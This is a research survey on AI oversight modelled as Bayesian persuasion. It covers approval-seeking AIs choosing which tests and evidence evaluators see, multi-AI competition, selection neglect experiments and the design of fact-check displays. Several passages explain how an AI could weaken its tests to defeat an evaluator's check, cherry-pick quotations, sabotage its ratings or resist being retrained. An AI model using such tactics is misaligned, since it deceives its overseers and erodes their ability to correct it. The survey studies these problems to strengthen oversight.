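An AI that summarises its own work or picks its own tests is also a sender. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, ask how much an evaluator can gain from the reports of an AI that seeks only approval. In their model, the evaluator guesses the answers to n yes-or-no questions and tries to get as many right as possible, while the AI tries to get as many "yes" guesses as possible. For example, each question could be whether a particular program is good, with "yes" meaning approval.

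They prove that if the AI uses its best selection rule, the evaluator gets at most 3/2 times as many answers right as with no report at all. The argument has three steps:

1. For each program, count 1 if the evaluator is right and 1 if the evaluator approves. The total is at most 2 for a good program and 1 for a faulty one. Summed over all programs, a higher number of approvals therefore lowers the most that the evaluator can get right.
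2. The AI can always secure a fair number of approvals. It draws an imaginary set of answers from the prior and reports that the truth is either this set or the real one, without saying which. The evaluator gives each set a 50% chance and can approve any program that is good in at least one of them.
3. The AI's best rule must win at least as many approvals as this. By the first step, the evaluator can then get at most (n + R₀)/2 answers right, where R₀ is the number they would get right without a report. Since R₀ is at least n/2, the ratio is at most 3/2.

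In other words, the report can remove at most half of the mistakes the evaluator would have made without it. Despite the title, this is a limit on how much evaluators can gain, not a guarantee that they gain anything. The gain is zero in the approval example, which has only one question. It is also zero for any number of programs whose qualities are independent, because the AI can treat each one as in the approval example. When qualities are correlated, a report that wins approval for one program may reveal the faults of another. In Yachbes and Tardos's example with the largest gain, the evaluator gets 3.9 of 6 answers right instead of 3.1. The maximum ratio of correct answers with the report to correct answers without it is between 39/31 (about 1.26) and 1.5.

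The bound assumes that a single AI knows all the answers, commits to its rule and shares the evaluator's prior. It also counts every mistake equally, so it doesn't apply if one undetected fault could matter more than all the others.

An AI with somewhat better goals might disclose much more. Kamenica and Gentzkow's example of a lobbyist trying to influence a politician also applies to an AI trying to influence an evaluator who wants scores to match the quality of the work. The AI wants a score of α × quality + (1 − α) × b, where b is a fixed target above the top of the scale, and each side's loss is the square of the gap between the actual score and the score it wants. Whatever the size of b, the AI does best by disclosing everything if α is above 1/2 and nothing if α is below 1/2. An AI that wants greatly inflated scores can therefore be fully informative, as long as the score it wants rises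 fast enough with the real quality.

Economists usually take the sender's goals as given, but developers can change an AI's goals by training it. AISI's open questions include this difference and the complication that an AI aware of its training may try to avoid being changed. In the approval example, rewarding the AI for correct verdicts instead of approvals would make its payoff convex, so full disclosure would become its best policy. The overseer would need to know which programs were good to give that reward, so this is most practical on cases with known answers.

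AISI also asks whether limiting the form of the message could make a misaligned AI reveal more. It could in the approval example, where an AI that must run either all the tests or none would run them all, because 30 approvals are better than 0. But this depends on evaluators rejecting untested work. If their approval threshold were below 30%, the AI would run no tests and win every approval.

Letting evaluators run their own check may not improve their verdicts, because the AI can weaken its tests in response. Suppose the check catches half of all faulty programs, whichever tests they have passed. If the AI kept the same tests, the check would catch 15 of the 30 faulty programs that pass, and the evaluator would judge 85 of the 100 programs correctly. But an AI that expects the check can weaken its tests until 60 faulty programs pass. The check catches 30 of them, the evaluator approves the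 other 30 along with the good ones, and correct verdicts fall back to 70. The AI can cancel the benefit of the check in this way unless the check catches more than 4/7 of the faulty programs.

Evaluators could instead commit to a stricter standard than they hold. If they announce that they will approve a program only when it is at least 90% likely to be good, the AI's best tests let through about 3 faulty programs with the 30 good ones, and evaluators are right on about 97 out of 100. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that a receiver who is able to commit could obtain full disclosure by committing to the sender's least preferred action whenever any doubt remained. But the verdicts would then reflect the announced standard, so an overseer who read them as evidence of values would infer a threshold of 90% for someone whose real threshold is 50%.

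### Several senders

Having several AIs report can also yield more information, depending on their objectives and the evidence they can produce. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) found that competition can increase or reduce disclosure, and identified the condition on the available evidence under which competing senders reveal at least as much as colluding ones. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) studies senders who each promote their own proposal. Each discloses more as the number of senders grows, and disclosure becomes complete in the limit of infinitely many.

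*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI systems made by different companies. It assumes that some weighted average of the AIs' payoffs, plus a constant, is always within ε of the user's payoff. For example, the payoff of each of several medical AIs might depend on both patients' recovery and the use of its sponsor's drugs. The biases towards different sponsors can cancel out in the average, even if each is large.

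Payoffs run from 0 to 1. If a perfectly aligned AI could lead the user to the best action, then in any equilibrium the user does at most 2ε worse than with that AI. This is because no AI in an equilibrium would gain by switching to an aligned AI's behaviour, so the switch can't raise the AIs' average payoff, taken with the same weights. That average is within ε of the user's payoff both before and after the switch, so the user would gain at most 2ε from it. The same bound holds, without the assumption about the best action, if the user tries all the AIs and then uses only the best one.

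To test whether the condition is realistic, Collina and colleagues created 100 versions of a language model by rewording a prompt, and looked for the weighted combination that best matched a target set of ratings. On ethical judgements, where the target ratings came from the same model with the original prompt, the best combination had about 52% less squared error than the best single version. On film ratings, which came from people, it had about 75% less. These are average errors, so they don't show that the general condition holds, because it limits the error for every action in every situation.

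The condition fails when all the AIs share a bias. If each agent in the approval example wants only approval, no weighting of their payoffs depends on whether a program is good. The smallest possible ε is then 0.5, so the guarantee allows a loss of 1, the whole scale. The agents could all settle on the weak tests, leaving the evaluator no better off. Systems from different developers might well share a bias if they are trained on similar human ratings.

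The condition isn't necessary, however. Suppose one AI wants every program approved and another wants every program rejected. Neither cares about quality, so ε is still 0.5. But whenever the evaluator is in doubt, one of the two AIs can improve its chances by adding evidence. If both can produce any evidence they like and neither can suppress the other's, they stop only when the evaluator knows which programs are good. Having AIs debate in front of a judge is based on the same kind of rivalry. Collina and colleagues note that a general result of this kind for opposed senders requires every state of the world to have a different best action, which is rarely true outside simple examples.

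The AIs also have to take each other into account. Collina and colleagues describe a prosecutor and a defence lawyer whose payoffs add up exactly to the judge's, so that ε is 0. If each chooses evidence without considering the other, the judge's payoff is 5/3, the same as with no evidence, instead of the possible 2. An evaluator who consults several separately trained systems therefore still needs to make them compete.

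Two other papers study settings with more than one sender. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026), AI providers compete for many users with different values, and competition leads them to reveal full information if they can tailor their service to each user. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) considers senders who each see only part of the truth, like agents reporting on separate parts of a project. The receiver can get truthful reports from all of them by committing to a partly random rule for acting on what they say.

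Wu and Ye studied these games in a 2021 laboratory experiment, described in a paper also called *Competition in Persuasion*. Single senders used noisy evidence and receivers followed it, much as Kamenica and Gentzkow predict. Adding a competing sender increased the total information and the receivers' earnings, although disclosure remained incomplete. The experiment supports the basic logic, but all the senders were people, so it doesn't show how an AI would choose its evidence.

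### What happens without commitment

The 60% approval rate depends on the sender's commitment to the tests. Suppose instead that an AI knows which programs are good and simply writes "pass" or "fail". It would write "pass" every time, so the evaluator would learn to ignore it and approve nothing. If the AI had to tell the truth but could stay silent, it would prove that the good programs were good. The evaluator would infer that the rest were faulty, and the approval rate would be 30%. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication gives the sender more than commitment does, so 60% is the highest approval rate a sender can get from an evaluator who reasons correctly in this example.

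Commitment is often realistic. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention clinical trials, which researchers have to register before enrolling patients if they want a major medical journal to consider the results. An overseer can make a similar commitment by publishing the code that selects the evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that the sender may hide some results if the receiver knows which test the sender chose and can verify any results the sender reports. For AI systems, Collina and colleagues argue that a model's fixed weights act as a commitment, because the model can't change its behaviour once deployed. They add that this argument becomes weaker as agents remember more from one session to the next.

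An overseer who only wants to learn values also needs commitment. Showing nothing yields 0.881 bits only if evaluators believe the overseer would have shown nothing no matter what the program was like. If they suspect the overseer is hiding bad results, their posterior falls below 0.3. At a posterior of 0.1, the verdict yields only 0.469 bits, and an overseer who still assumes 0.3 will mistake the evaluators' suspicion for a high threshold.

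### What happens without a shared prior

Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that sender and receiver start with the same beliefs. The persuasive tests leave no margin for error in this assumption. If the evaluator thinks that only 20% of programs are good, a pass raises their estimate to 37% instead of 50%, and the approval rate drops from 60% to zero. A cautious sender would use stronger tests. With full disclosure, different priors don't change the verdict, because the evidence shows whether the program is good.

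Displays that are good for learning values are the most vulnerable to this problem. Suppose an evaluator thinks 20% of programs are good and has a threshold of 25%. The evaluator rejects a program when shown no evidence, and an overseer who assumes a shared prior of 30% concludes that the threshold must be above 30%. More verdicts of the same kind can't correct the error, because a low prior and a high threshold can lead to the same verdicts.

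The overseer could tell evaluators the true share of good programs and let them check it against past cases. This still assumes that people update correctly. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* relaxes that assumption by including naive receivers in its model. A more direct remedy is to ask evaluators, along with each verdict, how likely they think the program is to be good. If an evaluator says 20% and rejects the program, their threshold for accepting it must be above 20%, whatever the overseer believed about the prior.

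## Evaluators who misjudge how their evidence was selected

The theory of persuasion assumes that evaluators know how the sender chose the evidence and allow for it, but many people don't. A naive evaluator treats the evidence as a random sample, while a sophisticated evaluator considers why the sender showed these items and not others.

Suppose again that 30% of a coding agent's programs are good. A good program passes any given test 90% of the time and a faulty one 50% of the time, independently of the other tests. The overseer runs ten tests and shows the evaluator three that the program passed.

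A naive evaluator assumes the three tests were picked at random. A good program is 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, times as likely to pass each test as a faulty one, so three passes multiply the odds that the program is good by 1.8³, or about 5.8. The probability that it is good rises from 30% to 71%. A sophisticated evaluator knows that the overseer searched ten results for three passes to show. Practically every good program has at least three, but so do 95% of faulty ones, so the probability rises only to 31%. If both evaluators approve programs that are at least 50% likely to be good, the naive one approves this program and the sophisticated one rejects it.

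An evaluator needs some knowledge of the selection rule to be sophisticated. If the overseer always shows every pass, an evaluator who knows this and sees three passes can infer seven failures, which makes the chance that the program is good less than 1 in 30,000.

### When silence counts as bad news

Sophisticated evaluators can force a sender to reveal everything, as long as the sender can prove what it reports. Milgrom (1981) made this argument about salesmen and buyers in *Good News and Bad News*, and Sanford Grossman published a similar one the same year.

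Suppose an AI's work has a quality score from 1 to 5, all equally common, and the AI can either prove its score or stay silent. If every AI stayed silent, evaluators would estimate a 3, so an AI with a 4 or 5 would do better to prove it. Silence would then mean a score between 1 and 3, or 2 on average, so an AI with a 3 would prove its score too. That brings the average for silence down to 1.5, and an AI with a 2 speaks up as well. Only the 1s are left, and evaluators know what their silence means. Economists call this unravelling. It needs five premises:

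- The AI has a score, and evaluators know that it has one. If half of all AIs had no score to report, silence would imply an average of about 2.6, and AIs with a 1 or 2 could hide among those with nothing to show.
- The AI can prove its score and can't fake a better one. Otherwise every AI would claim a 5.
- Proof is cheap. An AI with a 2 gains only half a point by proving it, so a cost equivalent to 0.6 points would keep it silent.
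- The AI always wants a higher estimate. A system that sometimes wanted to seem less capable would hide high scores as well as low ones.
- Evaluators read silence as bad news, and the AI expects them to. If they went on estimating a 3, AIs with a 1 or 2 would never disclose.

An overseer can influence the first three premises, for example by requiring a standard set of tests and publishing which ones the AI ran, but the last premise depends on how people reason.

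### Experiments on missing evidence

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested unravelling in a laboratory game in which senders could verifiably report a quality score to receivers or withhold it. Senders disclosed good scores and withheld bad ones. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and these expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers weren't sceptical enough when a score was withheld, so senders benefited from withholding bad scores.

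Receivers in that game had to work out the senders' strategy. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) removed this difficulty by telling participants the exact selection rule and checking that they understood it. A computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants were paid for estimating the average. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed, adding numbers from the other side only if there were fewer than three.

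In one task, participants who followed their first number saw 150, 110, 150 and 110. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, so each was worth 70 on average, and the best estimate was 110. Averaging only the visible numbers gives 130. The median answer was 120. In a control group that saw a 70 in place of each missing number, the median was 110.

That median of 120 is misleading, because few people consistently made a partial correction. Across three versions of the experiment, about half the participants followed an identifiable rule in at least three of their eight tasks. Of these, 87% either corrected fully for the missing numbers or ignored them completely. An overseer who models everyone as slightly naive would therefore be wrong about the large majority of the consistent participants.

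Enke's follow-up experiments suggest that participants often didn't think of the missing numbers. When asked directly, almost 80% could work out the average of numbers known to be above or below 100. A hint to pay attention to the numbers not shown cut the average error from 50% to 30% of the distance between the correct and the naive answer. Feedback on six earlier tasks made no difference. Participants also neglected the missing numbers more when the visible ones were harder to average, even though every missing number was a 70. If the same holds for evaluators, they will be less likely to wonder what the overseer left out of a log when the log is difficult.

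*Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect* (López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas, 2022) varied what participants knew about the rule that determined which evidence they saw. Each participant had a virtual urn of 100 balls, of which 10, 40 or 60 were red. In each of ten rounds, the computer drew five balls and showed all the red ones, but each blue one only 10% of the time. Each group had 62 participants.

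| What participants knew | Guesses of 60 red balls | Participants who won the prize |
|---|---|---|
| The exact selection rule | 31% | 55% |
| That some draws were hidden | 53% | 47% |
| Nothing about hidden draws | 57% | 39% |

Since the three urns were equally likely, about a third of the guesses should have been 60. Telling people the exact rule removed the bias, but warning them that some draws were hidden did not significantly change their guesses. The groups were equally confident. Their confidence grew over the rounds, even among people who kept seeing mostly red balls and knew that no urn was more than 60% red.

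The exact rule probably worked better here than in Enke's experiment because the correction was easier. Participants knew that there were five draws and that they saw every red one, so any draw they didn't see had to be blue. Evaluators who read an excerpt from an agent's log usually can't infer what was omitted by counting.

Selection by other people can mislead in the same way. In an investment game reported in *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024), people who learned from others' outcomes neglected selection and became too optimistic. The bias was worse when the others were more sophisticated. Evaluators who see only the work that an earlier reviewer let through may make the same mistake. The better the reviewer is at rejecting bad work, the more an evaluator who doesn't account for the rejections will overrate the agent.

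### Choosing what to highlight

*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* studies how an algorithm should select evidence for each kind of reader. The algorithm has access to all the features of a case and shows a person at most k of them. The algorithm and the person share an objective, which in the main version is to minimize the squared error of the person's estimate of all the features.

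The best rule for a sophisticated reader can convey information through the choice of what to report, which a naive reader misses. Suppose a program may have a minor fault, scored 1, and a major fault, scored 9, each with a probability of 50%. The algorithm can report on only one of them. If the program has exactly one fault, it reports whether the minor fault is present. Otherwise, it reports whether the major fault is present. A reader who knows this rule can always work out both. For example, "no minor fault" means that there is exactly one fault, so it must be the major one. A naive reader learns nothing about the major fault from the same report. Under this rule, the naive reader's average squared error is 10.25, compared with 0.25 if the algorithm always reported on the major fault.

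Designing for a naive reader can give up nearly all the information that a sophisticated reader would have learned from a code. But it is safer when the overseer doesn't know who is reading, because the naive reader is the worst case. Under any rule, a sophisticated reader with correct beliefs about the cases and the rule does at least as well as a naive one.

The rule for naive readers is also easier to find, because the algorithm can try every allowed set of features on the case at hand. With 43 features and at most three to show, that is 13,288 sets. For sophisticated readers, the problem is NP-hard even if the algorithm shows a single yes-or-no feature, so no known efficient method always solves it.

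If the features are independent and each is either present or absent, the best rule for naive readers is to show the features furthest from their usual values. Suppose an agent's work goes through a very large number of checks, each of which fails 20% of the time, and the reader can see a tenth of the results. Showing the same checks every time leaves an average squared error of 0.144 per check. Showing failures instead lowers the error to 0.096 for naive readers and to 0.080 for sophisticated readers, who can infer that some of the hidden checks passed.

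The rule has a guarantee for features that are only weakly related, but the guarantee is loose. With 20 yes-or-no features, five of them shown, it allows an extra squared error of 0.6 even if seeing those five never changes the expected value of any other feature by more than 0.01. For comparison, showing no features would give a squared error of at most 5.

The paper also simulates readers who estimate the prices and other features of 1,521 homes around Minneapolis. On a scale where showing nothing gives an error of 1, naive readers had an error of 0.39 when shown a fixed list of ten features. Choosing the ten features separately for each home reduced the error to 0.16, lower than the 0.24 from showing all 43 features other than the price.

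The paper's explanation is that weakly related features add noise to the reader's price estimate. Another reason must be that the algorithm knew each home's price and picked features that moved the estimate towards it. An overseer who doesn't know the right answer can't select evidence this way, and one who wants a particular answer could use the same method to steer naive readers to it. Sophisticated readers can misread a selection too. The simulated ones did slightly worse than the naive ones on the real homes, apparently because they drew inferences from a simplified model of the housing market.

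### The same verdict from different evaluators

The highlighting model is about helping people decide, but whether readers are naive or sophisticated matters just as much to an overseer who wants to learn their values. In the example of the three passed tests, approval shows that a naive evaluator's threshold is at most 71% and a sophisticated evaluator's is at most 31%. The naive evaluator may therefore think that approving a faulty program is up to 2.5 times as bad as approving a good one is good, while the sophisticated evaluator can think it at most 0.45 times as bad.

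An overseer who wrongly assumes that evaluators are sophisticated will therefore conclude that a naive evaluator with a threshold of 50% hardly minds faulty programs. If the overseer instead wrongly assumes that evaluators are naive, a sophisticated evaluator with the same threshold will look extremely strict, because a rejection would seem to put the evaluator's threshold above 71%.

Larger samples don't help if only some of the evaluators are naive. Suppose all of them have a threshold of 50% and half are naive. Half will approve the program and half will reject it, and as the sample grows, the overseer will become more certain that they disagree about values, even though they don't. An overseer who knows the proportions still learns less than one who knows which evaluators are naive. If every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely, a verdict yields about 0.88 bits when the overseer knows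 which kind of evaluator gave it, and 0.60 bits when they know only that half are naive.

The overseer can avoid the problem by choosing three tests before running any of them and showing all three results. The choice then carries no information about the program, and after three passes both kinds of evaluator should arrive at 71%. The overseer loses the advantage of picking surprising results to show, so this method suits cases meant for learning values better than cases where the verdict takes effect. Evaluators also have to believe that the tests were chosen in advance, because someone who wrongly suspects that the overseer picked the passes will end up at 31%.

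### Remedies

Stating the selection rule has the most direct experimental support, but only if the statement is exact and the correction is easy. A general warning did not help the people drawing from urns, and half the error remained in Enke's experiment despite exact instructions. Enke's hint is easy to add because it only has to remind people that something is missing. An overseer could also state on screen how much is missing and why, for example with "3 of 10 results shown, chosen because they passed". It would be better still to supply the missing results, as Enke did for the control group, with a line such as "7 other tests: 2 passed, 5 failed".

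Telling people how often senders disclose each score may also help. A 2015 version of *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* reported that this improved receivers' inferences.

If a random sample is shown beside the chosen items as a corrective, a naive evaluator will pool the two. In the example, that evaluator's odds on a good program are 5.5 times those of a sophisticated one. Adding the results of fresh, randomly chosen tests multiplies both evaluators' odds by the same number, so the ratio stays at 5.5. Enough random results would bring both evaluators to the right answer, but the chosen items add only the initial error. It is therefore better to show the random sample alone, unless the contrast makes evaluators realise that the other items were hand-picked.

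Random samples can still mislead people. In one of Enke's experiments, the computer showed participants four of eight numbers, chosen at random, and they knew the other four averaged 100. Many ignored the hidden numbers, as before, and so read too much into a small sample.

Letting evaluators request evidence helps those who think of asking. López-Pérez and colleagues note that people with few doubts about their guesses are unlikely to pay for more information about the selection, and their participants were as confident when they weren't told the selection rule as when they were. The overseer could instead require every evaluator to open a few hidden items before judging. Voluntary requests would still be worth recording, because someone who asks about the other seven tests is probably not naive.

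Measuring beliefs best protects the inference about values. As when priors differ, an overseer who asks evaluators how likely they think the program is to be good doesn't need to know how they reached the figure. Jin and colleagues found that receivers' actions were strongly related to their stated beliefs, which suggests that such answers are informative. The overseer should ask each time, because many of Enke's participants didn't stick to one way of reasoning. The overseer should also expect rounding, since 84% of the estimates in that experiment were multiples of 5. Asking doesn't improve the verdict, though, because a naive evaluator who reports a 71% chance that the program is good will still approve it when it is probably faulty.

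## Raw sources, AI reasoning and AI verdicts compared

An AI can do much of an evaluator's work in advance. To check a factual claim, for example, it can search for sources, quote the relevant passages, reason about them and give a verdict. The overseer then has to decide how much of this to show evaluators. Those who see only the sources still have to do the reasoning themselves. Showing them the verdict too may save them time, but it may also lead them to copy the AI's mistakes.

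In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared these options by having people judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's chatbot were accurate. The researchers used the majority verdict of three specially trained fact-checkers as the correct answer for each sentence.

### Ten ways to show a fact-check

The AI fact-checker in this study splits a sentence into claims, searches the web for evidence on each, picks out quotations, explains what they imply and rates the sentence as accurate or inaccurate. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the majority rating. Its confidence is the share of valid runs that agree with that majority.

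The AI rated 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Raters recruited online, who could search the web but had no AI help, were right 75.1% of the time. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for the raters' majority vote. Using the majority vote on those sentences and the AI's rating on the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%. That figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences.

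They then tested whether AI help would improve people's judgements of the hard cases. It might easily have made them worse, since the AI was less accurate on these sentences than the people it was helping. The researchers divided raters from the same pool into ten groups, spread those who had already taken part evenly among them, and gave each group a different display:

- One group had no AI help.
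- One saw the AI's search results.
- One saw the search results and the quotations that the AI had selected as evidence.
- Six saw various combinations of the AI's reasoning (with the evidence it cited), its verdicts and its confidence.
- One saw a "debate", in which one complete fact-check argued that the sentence was accurate and another argued that it was inaccurate.

All the groups could search the web themselves, and those with AI help read several warnings that it might be misleading.

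| Display | Accuracy on the 280 sentences | Effect when the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | |
| Search results | 68.7% | No detectable harm |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | No detectable harm |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | Significant harm |
| Debate | 64.9% | No detectable harm |

Only the search results with quoted evidence beat the unaided baseline of 67.3% by a statistically significant margin, a gain of 6 points. One of the paper's charts shows the baseline as 69.3%, which would reduce the gain to 4 points, but only 67.3% is consistent with the researchers' breakdown of results by whether the AI was right.

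The statistical support for this gain is fairly weak. Its p-value was 0.023, and the researchers compared nine displays with the baseline. If none of the nine had any effect, at least one would still differ from the baseline by this much about one time in five. The quoted evidence did significantly better than only two of the other displays, the debate and the verdicts with confidence. The results therefore show more clearly that the reasoning and verdicts added nothing useful to the evidence than that the evidence alone was the best display.

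Raters who saw the debate were the least accurate, although the difference from the baseline was not significant. Jain and colleagues don't generalize this result to all debates, because they hadn't trained the AI to argue both sides. The debate was also twice as long as the next longest display, so many raters may have stopped reading.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Evaluators over-rely on AI assistance when wrong assistance makes them judge worse than they would unaided, and under-rely on it when they fail to benefit from correct assistance. An average can hide both, because a display that makes people copy the AI helps them on some sentences and hurts them on others.

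The display with quoted evidence avoided most of this trade-off. When the AI's verdict was right, raters with the evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When the AI was wrong, raters with the evidence were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5%. That small improvement could be chance. Based on the error margins for similar comparisons in the study, the researchers could also have missed a drop in accuracy of about five points.

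Adding the reasoning and verdicts helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. The paper's statistical model implies that accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong fell to roughly 43%, worse than a coin toss. Given the overall accuracy of 69.8%, raters must have been right about 87% of the time when the AI was right. The verdicts also caused significant harm when raters saw them with only a confidence score. That score was fairly well calibrated and low for all 280 sentences, but raters still followed wrong verdicts.

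Among raters offered a bonus for accuracy, those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than unaided raters on the sentences the AI got wrong. The bonus equaled their hourly rate and required them to get at least 80% right. Unaided raters got 67.1% of the sentences the AI got wrong right with the offer, compared with 61.4% without it.

As Jain and colleagues point out, these measures sort the sentences by whether the AI's final verdict was right, even for displays that didn't include the verdict. Someone who saw only quotations can't have relied on a verdict, so their "over-reliance" means that the quotations misled them. The measure of under-reliance is looser still, because it counts every mistake on a sentence the AI got right. Unaided raters "under-relied" 28.7% of the time by this measure, although they had no AI to rely on. The measure would also count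 a rater who trusted the quotations completely but misread them.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the share of disagreements between a person and an AI in which the person adopts the AI's answer. A person is over-reliant if this share is higher than it would be for an ideal reasoner with the same information, and under-reliant if it is lower. Guo and colleagues object to the usual idea that appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, because people can't do this unless they have information that distinguishes good advice from bad.

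Suppose a rater and an AI disagree about 100 sentences, and the AI is right about 70 of them. The rater adopts the AI's answer for 90 sentences, picked more or less at random, and gets 63 of them right. The rater keeps their own answer for the other 10 and gets 3 right, for a total of 66. If nothing on the screen shows which advice is bad, the best policy is to follow all of it and get 70 right. By Guo and colleagues' definition, the rater therefore relies on the AI too little, even though 27 of their 34 mistakes come from accepting bad advice, which looks like over-reliance.

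Now suppose the display contains quotations that plainly contradict the AI in 20 of the 30 sentences it gets wrong. An ideal reader would reject the AI's answer in those 20 cases, accept it in the other 80, and get 90 right. The rater's 90% reliance is now too high, although their behaviour hasn't changed.

Guo and colleagues also divide the rater's loss into two parts. An ideal reader who had to accept exactly 90 of the AI's answers would get 80 right by rejecting 10 that are plainly wrong. So 10 of the 24 lost answers come from accepting too much advice, which they call reliance loss. The other 14 come from rejecting the wrong advice, which they call discrimination loss. Telling the rater how accurate the AI is could reduce reliance loss, but reducing discrimination loss requires a display that makes bad advice easier to recognise.

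To apply this method, an overseer needs to know what people would have answered without the AI. Jain and colleagues compared separate groups, so they measured how much each display changed average accuracy, but not how often people abandoned a correct answer. An overseer could measure this by recording each person's answer before revealing the AI's work.

### When a verdict is worth showing

The best display for accuracy also depends on how often the AI is right. The rough figures above allow a comparison of three policies, if people's accuracy on sentences the AI gets right and on those it gets wrong stays the same as the mix changes. Let q be the share of sentences the AI gets right. The expected accuracies are then

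- quoted evidence only: 79q + 64(1 − q)
- evidence, reasoning and verdicts: 87q + 43(1 − q)
- the AI's verdict with no human: 100q

When q is 60%, people are right 73% of the time if they see only the evidence and 69% if they also see the AI's verdicts, while the AI alone is right 60% of the time. The overseer should then show only the evidence, because the verdicts of such a weak AI mislead people. Adding the verdicts makes people more accurate once q exceeds about 72%. But once q exceeds about 77%, the AI alone is more accurate than people who see its verdicts, because they add mistakes of their own. Between those two thresholds, the three policies differ by only a few points, so an overseer who cares only about accuracy would almost never have a good reason to show the verdicts.

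The exact thresholds shouldn't be taken too seriously, because people would probably trust an AI more after seeing it succeed. There can also be reasons other than average accuracy to keep people involved. Jain and colleagues mention that a capable AI might deliberately sabotage its ratings. Its record on ordinary sentences would then be a poor guide to q, and a display that encourages people to copy its verdict would offer little protection.

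### Practised raters

The study's most accurate method used the AI's ratings for cases where its confidence was high and, for the rest, ratings from people who saw search results and quoted evidence. This method was 91.3% accurate, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% when the human raters were unaided.

The quotations can't account for all of the extra two points. With the same cut-off, a total of 91.3% implies that the raters were right about roughly 85% of the uncertain sentences, far more than the 73.3% that individual raters achieved with the same display. Majority voting probably explains part of the difference. Practice may explain some of it too, because the researchers had opened this experiment to everyone who had taken part before.

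A later wave of experiments supports the second explanation. Unaided raters judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. On the 280 uncertain sentences, their accuracy was 74.1%, and the quoted evidence no longer improved it significantly. Combined with the AI's ratings, majority votes were 90.5% accurate with the evidence and 90.3% without it. The full display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, significantly reduced individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences, from 74.1% to 70.0%.

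Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice, though people who return for more work may also have been better at it from the start. An overseer therefore can't test a display once and assume the result will hold for other evaluators, or for the same ones a few months later. The AI will also change. The sentences date from late 2023 and early 2024, and the fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, so a current system would probably leave fewer cases where unaided people do better.

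The quoted evidence is also selective, because the AI chose the quotations. Its developers had trained it to look for evidence both for and against each claim, and a program checked that every quotation came word for word from the search results. An AI aiming for a particular verdict could quote just as accurately but leave out contrary evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that such cherry-picked evidence could be highly persuasive. The DeepMind result therefore supports showing sources that an AI has honestly tried to balance, but it may not hold for sources from an AI seeking approval.

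### Explanations and sources in other studies

Before language models became common, many researchers hoped that explanations would help people recognise an AI's mistakes. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2021) tested this by having people judge whether reviews were positive or negative and answer questions from a law school admission test. Some people saw only the AI's answer and confidence, and others also saw explanations, such as highlighted words or a short argument for the answer.

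On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. When people saw the AI's answer and confidence, they were right 89% of the time, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the answer. On both the beer reviews and the law school questions, such explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

Book reviews were a partial exception, where explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. The researchers suggest that the AI's errors on these reviews were so obvious to most people that they learned to ignore the AI. Participants had an unusually good chance to learn this because they got feedback after every review, which evaluators in real oversight rarely get.

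Language models made the explanations more fluent, and the same problem returned on a larger scale. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 people check difficult claims about topics covered in Wikipedia. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, wrote the explanations and was right 78% of the time.

| What people saw | Overall accuracy | When the explanation was right | When the explanation was wrong |
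|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| The AI's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

For the first two displays, the last two columns show how people did on the same claims without seeing the explanation. People who read a wrong explanation did far worse than those who had no evidence at all. An overseer who looked only at the overall figures would miss this and would probably choose explanations over passages, because the figures are almost identical and people needed 1.0 minute per claim with explanations instead of 2.5 with passages. Showing both reduced over-reliance, but people were no more accurate than with the passages alone. Each display had only 16 readers, but Jain and colleagues later found the same pattern on harder cases with a much better AI.

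Sources help only if people look at them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that adding sources to an AI's answers reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased it on right ones. But in earlier studies, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to sources. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues put two documents for each claim on the same screen as the AI's prediction, one click away. Of their 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any.

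With the evidence this close at hand, explanations did no detectable harm. Participants accepted 36% of the AI's wrong predictions without an explanation and 39% with a standard one, a difference that wasn't significant. They accepted 32% when the explanation focused on the AI's uncertainty. But explanations reduced reading. Without one, 83% of participants opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% with one.

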